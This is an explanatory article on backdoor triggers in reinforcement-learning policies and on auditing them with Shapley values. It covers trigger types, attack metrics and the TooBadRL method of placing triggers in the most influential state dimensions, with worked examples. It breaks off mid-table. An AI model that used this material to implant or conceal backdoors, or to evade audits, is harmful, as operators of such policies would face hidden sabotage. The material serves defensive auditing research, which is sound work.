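# Finding backdoor triggers in reinforcement-learning policies with Shapley values

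## Reinforcement-learning policies, hidden triggers and the auditor's problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, a function (now usually a neural network) that maps what the program observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A policy can carry a backdoor, implanted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the observations. Anyone who buys or downloads a policy therefore has a reason to audit it before use. One candidate tool is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides a policy's output among its numerical inputs, in the hope that the inputs carrying the trigger will stand out.

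### A control task

In CartPole, a policy must balance a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track (*Cart Pole*, in the documentation of the Gymnasium software library). At each time step, the policy observes the state, which here is a list of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. Each number is one state dimension. The policy has two actions, pushing the cart left or pushing it right. Every step brings a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a policy that lasts all 500 steps gets a return of 500.

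$\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. A sensible CartPole policy gives "push right" a high probability when the pole leans right, since the push brings the cart back under the pole. The policy learns this rule in training, and the rule is spread over the weights of a network, so no one can simply look it up. The same is true of any other rule that an attacker adds.

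### What makes a policy backdoored

Let $\delta(s)$ stand for the state $s$ with the trigger in it, and $a^+$ for the action that the attacker wants. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, describe the attacker's aims as two errors to minimise, one for stealth and one for success. In simplified form, a policy $\pi^\dagger$ is backdoored when, for clean states $s$,

$$V_{\pi^\dagger}(s) \approx V_{\pi}(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi^\dagger(a^+ \mid \delta(s)) \approx 1 .$$

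Here $\pi$ is a policy trained by the same method without tampering, and $V$ is a policy's expected return from $s$ onward in the normal task. Where actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, no policy will match $a^+$ exactly, so the success condition only requires the action to be close to it. Backdoors enter a policy through poisoned training.

The stealth condition compares only the policies' returns, not their actions. Two policies can balance a pole for equally long while pushing at different moments, so a difference in behaviour between a suspect policy and a clean one is weak evidence of a backdoor. Some definitions are stricter. In *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which concerns programs that control mobile radio networks, the backdoored policy agrees with an expert policy on all the states that the expert normally visits. An auditor who watches only normal operation would then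 see no sign of the backdoor.

Definitions also differ on what the policy does after the trigger. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) defines a backdoored policy piecewise, as a competent policy $\pi_{\text{win}}$ on ordinary states and a harmful policy $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ on triggered states. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses the same construction. $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ may take a different action in each triggered state, which is harder to recognise than one fixed action. A fixed action is simpler and better suits a method that explains one output at a time.

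Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, give a measure for each condition. The attack success rate is the share of $N$ trigger occurrences at which the policy takes the target action:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\pi^\dagger(\delta(s_i)) = a^+\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it fails, and where continuous actions count as a match within a small tolerance. Normal task performance rescales the average return $\bar G$ on the untampered task, so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy that reaches the target return scores 1:

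$$\text{performance} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\bar G - B_{\text{random}}}{B_{\text{target}} - B_{\text{random}}},\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

The clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. For CartPole, Ma and colleagues report an average return of 497.89 while the backdoor is inactive, 8.21 while it is active, and 18.32 for a policy that pushes at random. With 500 as the target, normal task performance is about 0.996. A buyer who tests this policy without the trigger will be satisfied with it, although it does worse than random pushing when the trigger is present.

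Some backdoors work less well. When Ma and colleagues added backdoors to robot-control policies that had already finished training, the average attack success rate in the basic setting was only 0.178. A weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker, but it also leaves fainter traces. An auditor cannot compute the attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger and the target action. Anyone with a copy of the environment can measure normal task performance, but the attacker has taken care to keep it high.

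### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger sets one state dimension to a fixed value. In one of the CartPole backdoors that Ma and colleagues study, a position reading of −4.8 makes the policy push right. The sensor range allows that value, but the episode ends once the cart passes 2.4 units, so the reading never occurs during the normal task. Their other examples also use a single sensor. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the trigger is a body angle of 5, and in Half Cheetah, a running robot, it is a forward velocity of −5. Some policies carry more than one backdoor, so an auditor who finds one trigger still has to look for others. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, −1.5 in one dimension makes the policy do nothing, and 3.14 in another makes it fire the main engine.

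A patch covers several dimensions at once. Guo and Huang write it with a mask:

$$\delta(s) = m \odot s + (1-m)\odot \Delta .$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where the mask $m$ is 1, the state keeps its real value, and where it is 0, the trigger pattern $\Delta$ replaces that value. A one-dimensional trigger therefore has a mask with a single zero. When the state is an image, each pixel supplies one or more dimensions, and the example trigger in *BehaviorGuard* (2026) is a three-by-three-pixel patch in the upper left corner. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used small printed patches against a physical TurtleBot3 robot. In that attack, the attacker controls part of the camera image, while the readings from the laser scanner and the wheels vary from run to run. Unlike a one-dimensional trigger, a patch alters several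 values, and the policy may respond to any one of them or only to all of them together.

The triggers described so far have been foreign to the task. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call these simple triggers and distinguish them from in-distribution triggers. If $\Omega$ is the set of observations that the environment can produce, a simple trigger is a pattern in observations outside $\Omega$, and an in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations inside it. One of their simple triggers, for the video game Boxing, multiplies every number in the game's memory by 10 and takes the remainder after division by 255. The average reward fell from 52 to −66 when it was present. This trigger applies to every state dimension, so a short list of dimensions could not locate it.

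Ashcraft and Karra illustrate an in-distribution trigger with the game Breakout. If the state holds the speed, direction and location of the ball and the location of the player, the trigger could be one particular combination of speed, direction and ball location. Each value is ordinary by itself, and the combination is possible but rare. They also built a working case in a grid world where a program must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross or "T" of lava squares. The program reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern, but walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 when it was in view.

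TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, took up the idea in an environment called Randomized LavaWorld. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes it. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and must reach the bottom right. Lava squares are placed at random, but always leave a safe path. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, one in the centre and one on each side of it, which can appear by chance but rarely does. When the cross is in view, a backdoored agent heads for one of its squares instead of the goal. Since the view moves with the agent, the same cross falls on different state dimensions from one step to the next, so no single set of dimensions carries the trigger for the whole policy.

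Researchers disagree on whether such patterns fit the definition of a backdoor attack. Rathbun and colleagues require that triggered states lie entirely outside the normal ones, which rules out the lava cross. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesize that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because detectors tend to look for anomalies. That is plausible, but an attacker who hides a trigger among ordinary states also takes some risk that ordinary use will set it off. An auditor running the policy in an untampered environment might encounter a lava cross but will never see a CartPole position of −4.8.

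A trigger can also consist of another agent's movements. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) studied two-player contests between simulated robots, where the attacker controls the opponent but cannot directly alter the victim's observations. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a moment, which reduced the victim's winning rate by between 17% and 37%. In a driving task from TrojAI, bystanders that normally wander at random could instead flank the vehicle or follow behind it. When a backdoored policy detected this formation by lidar, a laser range-finder, it steered toward the obstacle it should have avoided.

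A trigger made of movements unfolds over time, so a method that looks at only one state cannot capture all of it. *BehaviorGuard* separates instant triggers, which a single observation contains, from sequential ones, such as a series of actions over four time steps. Wang and colleagues gave the victim a network with memory so that the backdoor would stay active after the opponent had resumed normal play. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem in a maze where the trigger is a pattern of wall colours, which is out of view by the time the program reaches the fork. An auditor who asks which dimensions of the present state caused the wrong turn will therefore miss the trigger. The method has a fair chance only if the trigger is in the state at the moment of the action or the auditor treats the recent history as part of the state.

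### What the auditor has to work with

Reese and colleagues assume a buyer who has outsourced the training of a model and must decide whether to trust it. The buyer has two tasks, detection (deciding whether the policy has a backdoor) and location (identifying the state dimensions that carry the trigger). A method that succeeds at one may fail at the other. A detector may return a single probability for a whole network without showing where the trigger is. A ranking of dimensions by importance always puts some dimension at the top, even in a clean policy, so a top rank alone is not evidence of a backdoor.

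A network that reliably makes the same mistake may be backdoored or badly trained. Even a well-trained network with no backdoor can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone searched for after training to cause an error. According to Reese and colleagues, false alarms from such causes were a problem throughout TrojAI. An auditor who finds a strange input that produces a strange result therefore still has to argue that somebody planted the fault.

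How far an audit can get depends on what material comes with the policy, and three situations are worth keeping apart.

In the most limited setting, the auditor has only the policy and clean states. *ORAN-DEFEND* assumes that the defender cannot look inside the policy but can run it in a trusted environment without triggers, collecting 2,048 clean states by default. The auditor can also test the policy on states that the environment would never produce, because a policy is a function that returns an output for any vector of the right length, but it is hard to know which inputs to try.

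In another situation, the auditor has logs from real use that may contain triggered states. Guo and Huang study a similar problem, in which the defender first observes the policy in a clean environment and then must judge each incoming state during deployment, without access to later steps. They note that an earlier defence, SHINE, needs complete episodes before it can identify suspicious steps. This requirement makes it harder to stop an attack in progress but doesn't hinder an audit after the fact. However, the logs are unlabelled, and the auditor may not know whether they contain any triggered states.

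In the most informative situation, the auditor also has reference models, which are similar policies known to be clean or backdoored that can be used to train a detector. TrojAI supplied 238 training models for its first lava environment and 222 for Randomized LavaWorld. Across the programme, about half of the models had backdoors. Later rounds released fewer models, and some offered just one clean and one backdoored example, because the organisers wanted methods that could work with a realistically small number of them. Someone who has bought a single policy for an unusual machine will probably have no reference models, and making them means training many policies for the same task.

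### An example policy

The following policy is an invention for illustration. It observes four dimensions, $s_1$ to $s_4$, and chooses between "push left" and "push right". Let $h_1$ be 1 if $s_1$ is high and 0 if it is low, and let $h_2$ do the same for $s_2$. The probability of "push right" is

$$p(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_4 = t, \\ 0.2 + 0.3\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

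The policy ignores $s_3$. The trigger is the value $t$ in $s_4$, the target action is "push right", and the attack success rate is 1. On clean states the probability is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the policy acts exactly as it would without the backdoor.

Suppose the auditor has only clean states, in which $s_4 \neq t$. Changing $s_4$ to another clean value does not affect the probability, and neither does changing $s_3$, so the auditor cannot tell the dangerous dimension from the harmless one using these states. Now suppose that a log contains one triggered state, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ both low. The policy returns a probability of 1. Replacing $s_4$ with an ordinary value lowers the probability to 0.2, while changing $s_3$ has no effect. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ had both been high, replacing $s_4$ would have lowered the probability only to 0.6, so the apparent effect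 of the trigger depends on the values of the other dimensions.

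## How Shapley values divide a policy's action among state dimensions

In the example policy, the trigger appears to have an effect of 0.8 in one state and 0.4 in another, and there is no reason to prefer either number as the contribution of $s_4$. The Shapley value, a standard solution to this problem from cooperative game theory, averages a player's contribution over every group the player might join. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to measure how much taking part in a game is worth to a player.

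### Cooperative games

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(C)$ to every coalition $C$, which can be any subset of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) applies such games to markets and defines $v(C)$ as the amount that the members of $C$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do.

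In one of that paper's games, each player owns one glove, a matching pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two players own right gloves and one owns a left glove. A coalition is worth 1 if it has the left glove and at least one right glove, and 0 otherwise. Player $i$'s marginal contribution to a coalition $C$ is the value the player adds by joining it, $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$. A right-glove owner adds 1 when joining only the left-glove owner, and 0 when joining a coalition that already has a pair.

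Now let the players arrive in a random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, and let $P_i(O)$ be the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $O$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average marginal contribution:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[v\big(P_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(O)\big)\Big].$$

Each right-glove owner completes a pair in only one of the six orders, the one where the left-glove owner comes first and this owner comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6. The left-glove owner, who has the scarcer glove, completes the pair in the other four orders and gets 2/3 of the dollar.

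Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$. If $C$ has $k$ members, $k!\,(n-k-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders have exactly those members before $i$ and everyone else after. Write $w_k = k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$ for that share. The same average is then a weighted sum over the coalitions that $i$ could join:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k \sum_{\substack{C \not\ni i \\ |C| = k}} \big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

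With four players, the weight is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/12 for each coalition of one or two players, and 1/4 for the coalition of all three other players. The weights for each coalition size therefore sum to 1/4.

### Turning a policy into a game

To apply Shapley values to a policy $\pi$, an auditor picks one state $s$ (the explained state) and one action $a$. The state dimensions are the players. The coalition value $v(C)$ is the probability that the policy takes $a$ when only the dimensions in $C$ keep their values from $s$. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call this the discrete policy game. It is part of their SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), first presented at a conference in 2023.

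A dimension cannot simply stay away, as a glove owner can. A network with four inputs needs four numbers, so the auditor must choose a removal rule, a way of filling in the absent dimensions. The simplest rule takes the replacements from a fixed baseline $b$, a reference state chosen beforehand (other rules draw them at random from recorded states):

$$v(C) = \pi(a \mid s_C,\, b_{N\setminus C}).$$

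The right-hand side is the policy's output at a hybrid state, which takes its values for the dimensions in $C$ from the explained state and the rest from the baseline. The hybrid is the explained state when $C$ contains every dimension and the baseline when $C$ is empty. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines the same rule for machine-learning models in general and calls it Baseline Shapley.

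Beechey and colleagues object to filling gaps with a placeholder because a policy can't be expected to treat a certain value as "unknown" unless it was trained to. The objection is fair when the question is how an agent would behave without the missing information. But an auditor wants to know how the output changes when some of the input numbers change. Hybrid states show this directly, though the result is relative to one particular $b$.

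When actions are continuous, any exact action generally has probability zero, so Beechey and colleagues instead explain the policy's expected action, such as the expected torque on a pendulum. A robot with six motors would need six games, one for each motor's torque.

Four dimensions give $2^4 = 16$ hybrid states, and twenty give more than a million. Beechey and colleagues describe a version of Minesweeper with 16 dimensions as near the limit of exact calculation. Beyond that, an auditor has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

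*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions with the environment, or one choice of action in a given state. The policy game explains one choice of action, but a buyer wants a verdict on the whole policy.

### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Beechey and colleagues restate four of them for policies.

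Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole change in the action's probability:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid b).$$

If the policy is equally likely to take the action at the baseline and in the explained state, the Shapley values sum to zero, although some may be positive and others negative.

Shapley values are linear, so if a policy follows $\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step and $\omega$ otherwise, each dimension's value is $\alpha$ times its value for $\pi$ plus $1-\alpha$ times its value for $\omega$. An attacker who mixes a backdoored policy with a clean one at $\alpha = 0.1$ cuts the trigger's Shapley value to a tenth, if the clean policy ignores that dimension. The backdoor then also works only about a tenth as often.

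Symmetry means that two dimensions get equal Shapley values if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, even if their readings differ or are in different units.

The nullity axiom gives a Shapley value of zero to any dimension that never changes the coalition value. It is the most useful axiom for an audit because it implies that if $s_4$ has a non-zero value, changing $s_4$ alters the policy's output in at least one hybrid state. A value of zero is weaker evidence that the policy ignores a dimension, because opposite effects can cancel. If a dimension raises the probability by 0.3 in half of the orders and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its Shapley value is zero even though the policy depends on it.

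*A value for n-person games* determines the value uniquely from three axioms, and Beechey and colleagues remark that nullity follows from efficiency, linearity and symmetry. This holds only under the original, stronger form of efficiency, which Sobolev writes out in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*. If the players in some set $T$ produce everything, so that $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, then their values must add up to $v(T)$. Adding an irrelevant player to $T$ leaves that total unchanged, so the irrelevant player gets nothing. With efficiency as Beechey and colleagues state it, an equal split among all dimensions satisfies the other three axioms, and only nullity rules it out. In a triggered state of the example policy where the total is 0.8, an equal split would give each of the four dimensions 0.2, including $s_3$, which the policy ignores.

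Uniqueness also means less for a policy than for a market. Shapley's theorem picks out one division for each game, but the auditor defines the game by choosing a removal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have built many different games from the same model, with very different attributions, and can cite the theorem for each. They argue that the axioms should hold for the model itself and not just for $v$. The fixed baseline does well by this standard. If the policy never uses a dimension, replacing it doesn't change the action in any hybrid state, so its Shapley value is zero. Converting a pole's angle from degrees to radians in the state, the baseline and the policy together also leaves every coalition value unchanged, which matters for a state vector that mixes metres, angles and speeds.

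Some of the economic assumptions behind the Shapley value do not fit state dimensions well. Shapley assumed that players can transfer their winnings to one another, which has no meaning for a cart's velocity. Many treatments of cooperative games also assume that merging two coalitions never reduces their joint worth. Beechey and colleagues drop this assumption because learning the value of one more dimension can easily make an action less likely. Fairness is a poor reason for an auditor to choose the Shapley value, since state dimensions cannot be treated unfairly. More relevant reasons are that the values add up to the whole change in probability and that, with a fixed baseline, a dimension the policy ignores gets none of it.

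### The example policy worked through

In a baseline where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are low and $s_4$ has an ordinary value, the example policy pushes right with probability 0.2. In the triggered state being explained, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are high and $s_4 = t$, that probability is 1. The Shapley values must therefore sum to $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

Dimension $s_3$ contributes nothing to any coalition, and leaving it out does not affect the values of the others. That leaves six orders in which the other three dimensions can go from their baseline values to their real ones:

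| Order | Contribution of $s_1$ | Contribution of $s_2$ | Contribution of $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1, s_2, s_4$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $s_1, s_4, s_2$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $s_2, s_1, s_4$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $s_2, s_4, s_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| $s_4, s_1, s_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $s_4, s_2, s_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

For instance, in the order $s_2, s_4, s_1$, restoring $s_2$ raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, restoring $s_4$ raises it from 0.3 to 1, and restoring $s_1$ changes nothing. Every row adds up to 0.8, so the averages also add up to 0.8.

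The sum over coalitions gives the same answer for $s_4$. With $s_3$ back in the game, and the terms grouped by the size of the coalition that $s_4$ joins,

$$\phi_4 = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.5+0.7+0.8) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.4+0.5+0.7) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.4) = 0.60 .$$

Without the trigger, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are still high but $s_4$ is ordinary. The probability is 0.6, and the Shapley values must sum to 0.4. In any order, high $s_1$ adds 0.3, high $s_2$ adds 0.1, and $s_4$ adds nothing.

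| Explained state | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ | $\phi_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The dimension that carries the trigger has a distinctive Shapley value in the triggered state, but in the clean state its value is indistinguishable from that of the unused $s_3$. The values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ fall by half when the trigger is present, because each is added after the trigger in half of the orders, when the trigger already determines the action.

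Replacing one dimension of the triggered state at a time would have worked better here. The probability changes only when $s_4$ is replaced, so this test identifies $s_4$ alone, whereas the Shapley values also give 0.15 to $s_1$, which is not part of the trigger. The test also takes five evaluations of the policy instead of sixteen. The averaging in Shapley values is worth the extra evaluations when either of two dimensions can produce the action without the other.

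### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An example from Beechey and colleagues shows such a case. A self-driving vehicle reads a road sign at each junction, with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. The example compares two agents that could be driving it. Agent A follows the arrow and turns at random if the arrow is hidden. Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10 miles, and turns at random only if it sees neither. The probability of turning right, and the resulting Shapley values, are:

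| Agent | Both visible | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Value of arrow | Value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For Agent B, hiding one item at a time has no effect, so a one-at-a-time test would assign zero to both the arrow and the distance. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The two agents behave identically when the whole sign is visible, so the difference between their attributions comes entirely from how they act when they see only part of it. In this example, Beechey and colleagues had to assume how the agents act on a partial sign. With a fixed baseline, an auditor can observe the corresponding behaviour by running the policy on hybrid states.

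The Shapley values described so far explain the agent's behaviour, meaning the probability of an action. SVERL also explains outcomes and predictions. Outcomes are the consequences of behaviour, in particular the expected return. Predictions are estimates of the return, made by the agent or by an observer. Behaviour, outcomes and predictions each have their own game and Shapley values.

In the outcome game, the coalition value is the expected return when the agent acts on partial information at the explained state and on full information everywhere else. Each turn in the road-sign task gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives 10. From the first junction, left and right lead to routes of equal length, so the return is 8 whatever the agent sees. The arrow and the distance therefore both have an outcome value of zero there, even though they determine which way the agent turns.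 At the second junction, turning left reaches the destination for a return of 9, while turning right leaves the map for a return of −1. An agent that turns at random there has an expected return of 4, which is 5 less than the return for turning left. For Agent A, the arrow gets the full difference of 5. For Agent B, the arrow and the distance get 2.5 each.

Shapley values for predictions are different again. An observer who knows only that the vehicle is at one of the two junctions expects a return of 8.5. At the first junction the return is 8, and either the arrow or the distance on the sign is enough to identify the junction, so each gets −0.25. At the second junction each gets +0.25. The distance helps the observer predict the return even if the vehicle never uses it. Beechey and colleagues show a sharper contrast with noughts and crosses. If an agent plays perfectly against a perfect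 opponent, every game is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square gets a Shapley value of zero for prediction. But in the outcome game, the opponent's two marks in a row get the largest values, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block the third and lose.

An audit for triggers needs the behaviour game, because that game divides the probability of the action the attacker wants among the state dimensions. Predictions come from another function, often a separate network that the buyer never receives. That network's output may depend on dimensions that don't affect the policy, or may be unaffected by the one that carries the trigger.

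Outcomes are a closer call. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and let $\phi_i^{a}$ be dimension $i$'s value in the behaviour game for action $a$. If the episode never comes back to $s$, the coalition value in the outcome game is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy might take with partial information, and linearity gives

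$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \sum_a \phi_i^{a}\, Q(s,a).$$

With two actions, anything that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount, so the sum reduces to $\phi_i^{\text{right}}\,[\,Q(s,\text{right}) - Q(s,\text{left})\,]$. At the second junction, turning left is worth 10 more than turning right, and the arrow raises Agent A's probability of turning left by 0.5, which gives the 5 above.

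For a two-action policy, then, the outcome game ranks the dimensions exactly as the behaviour game does, unless both actions are equally good. It also shows whether the effect is harmful, and by how much. If pushing right in the triggered state earns the example policy 20 points less return than pushing left, the outcome value of $s_4$ is $0.60 \times (-20) = -12$, so the policy would do better there without the reading. A large behaviour value, by contrast, is normal for a useful sensor. The outcome game also helps when the harmful action differs between triggered states, as in the backdoors of Guo and Huang, because return has the same units in every state.

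The outcome game requires a working copy of the environment, or a trustworthy estimate of $Q$, for the triggered state. It also changes the agent's behaviour only at the explained state. One wrong push seldom topples a pole, so a backdoor that works through many small errors may have tiny outcome values at every step. An auditor relying on outcomes alone would also miss a trigger at a place like the first junction, where changing the action doesn't reduce the return. It makes more sense to look for suspicious dimensions with the behaviour game and then use outcomes to judge the harm.

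### Policies with many actions

When a policy has more than two actions, each state dimension has one Shapley value per action. A dimension's values sum to zero across the actions, because the action probabilities add up to 1 in every hybrid state. The auditor must either look at all of the values or pick one action, most naturally the one the policy took.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extend Shapley attribution to games with up to 18 actions. They run a trained policy for 1,000 episodes, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and compute a vector of Shapley values for each state. They then fit a simple surrogate policy to all the recorded state-action pairs. The surrogate is a decision tree, a logistic regression or a linear regression. The logistic regression gives a probability for each action, while the linear regression outputs one number, which they round to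 the nearest action code. An earlier method, SILVER, handled only two actions and fitted its surrogate to a small set of specially chosen points.

Qian and colleagues trained the original policies with the standard algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C. The table gives the surrogates' return as a percentage of the original policy's return.

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
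|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman (9 actions), PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner (18 actions), PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander (4 actions), PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

Agreement with the original policy is a poor predictor of return. For the DQN lander, the tree matched the policy's action in 78% of states and logistic regression matched it in 73%, yet the tree earned less than a quarter of logistic regression's return.

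These figures are evidence about the surrogates but hardly any about the Shapley values, which aren't used in the fitting. Lunar Lander gives some support for the attributions, because its eight dimensions have physical meanings. Vertical velocity had the largest average influence under all three algorithms, as expected for a craft that has to control its descent. In the two video games, the dimensions are 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning, so an auditor could not use a high value for feature 13 to identify which pixels held a trigger.

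For a policy that outputs probabilities, they define the coalition value using the probability of one chosen action. For a policy that returns a single action, they average the actions themselves. Averaging is reasonable when the two actions are −1 and 1, but in Lunar Lander, code 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so an even mixture of left and right averages out to the main engine. Qian and colleagues call linear regression on action codes ill-posed for a similar reason. Using the probability of one chosen action avoids the problem, even for a policy that always returns one definite action, where the probability is 1 if the policy picks the chosen action and 0 if it does not.

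In both video games, the A2C policy's Shapley values were close to zero throughout because it took the same action in every recorded state, leaving no change in action to divide among the state dimensions. A backdoored policy that always pressed one button until its trigger appeared would also have Shapley values near zero if the recorded states and the replacement values were all clean.

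## Ranking dimensions by average Shapley value

Researchers usually explain a whole policy, rather than one action in one state, by computing Shapley values in many states and averaging them. Saulières describes this as an established method, with the states drawn from one episode or several. Researchers often use SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a family of methods that estimate Shapley values from a limited sample of coalitions.

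In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same average for an attack. They rank a policy's dimensions by influence and put the trigger in the most influential one, much as earlier attackers used SHAP to choose triggers for malware classifiers. An auditor might hope to find such a trigger at the top of the same ranking when it is run on a finished policy.

### How the ranking works

The attacker first trains the policy normally until its performance levels off, so the ranking describes a clean policy. A sample of background states then supplies the baseline $b$, in which each entry is the mean of one dimension over the sample. Next the attacker takes $M$ states to explain, $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(M)}$, and estimates every dimension's Shapley value in each of them, using between 100 and 10,000 coalitions per state. The global importance of dimension $i$ is its average absolute value:

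$$I_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\phi_i\big(s^{(m)}\big)\right| .$$

The attacker sorts the dimensions by $I_i$ and keeps the top $K$. Li and colleagues favour $K = 1$.

Without the absolute value, positive and negative Shapley values could cancel and make a useful dimension look unimportant. In CartPole, a pole leaning right makes "push right" more likely and one leaning left makes it less likely. If the angle's Shapley value is 0.4 in half of the states and −0.4 in the other half, the plain average is zero, while the global importance is 0.4. However, taking the absolute value removes the sign, so $I_i$ no longer shows which action the dimension makes more likely.

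Li and colleagues define the coalition value as the policy's expected output when only some dimensions are known, but they compute it by setting the unknown dimensions to their means. A neural network's output at an average input is generally not its average output, so the computed value generally differs from the defined one. When a policy has several actions, an attacker can rank dimensions for the action the backdoor should produce. An auditor does not know which action that is and would have to repeat the ranking for each one.

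### Influence and the success of an attack

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues implanted a backdoor in one dimension at a time and compared the results with the Shapley values. They used four tasks: Acrobot (swinging a two-link pendulum up to a target height), BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on uneven ground), Pendulum and Hopper. All the policies were trained with the PPO algorithm, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

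They scored each backdoor with the harmonic mean of normal task performance and attack success rate,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{performance} \times \text{ASR}}{\text{performance} + \text{ASR}},$$

which is low if either one is low. In all four tasks, dimensions with higher Shapley values tended to get higher scores. Some low-ranked dimensions scored below 0.2, particularly in BipedalWalker and Hopper. If normal performance stays perfect, a score of 0.2 means that the trigger works about one time in nine.

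A likely reason is that a policy already responds strongly to the dimensions it uses, so further training can build the backdoor on existing connections, whereas it has to create a response to a dimension the policy ignores. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Li and colleagues report the relation as a general tendency, without a correlation coefficient.

They also compared a trigger in the top-ranked dimension with triggers spread over the top half of the dimensions and over all of them:

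| Task | Measure | Top dimension | Top half | All dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Performance | 1.0000 | 0.9981 | 1.0000 |
| | ASR | 0.9989 | 0.9986 | 0.9926 |
| | Score | 0.9994 | 0.9983 | 0.9963 |
| BipedalWalker | Performance | 0.9787 | 0.9691 | 0.9291 |
| | ASR | 0.9807 | 0.9817 | 0.9972 |
| | Score | 0.9796 | 0.9754 | 0.9619 |
| Pendulum | Performance | 1.0000 | 0.9712 | 0.9739 |
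| | ASR | 0.9439 | 0.9502 | 0.9491 |
| | Score | 0.9711 | 0.9606 | 0.9613 |
| Hopper | Performance | 1.0000 | 0.9718 | 0.9581 |
| | ASR | 0.9673 | 0.9729 | 0.9816 |
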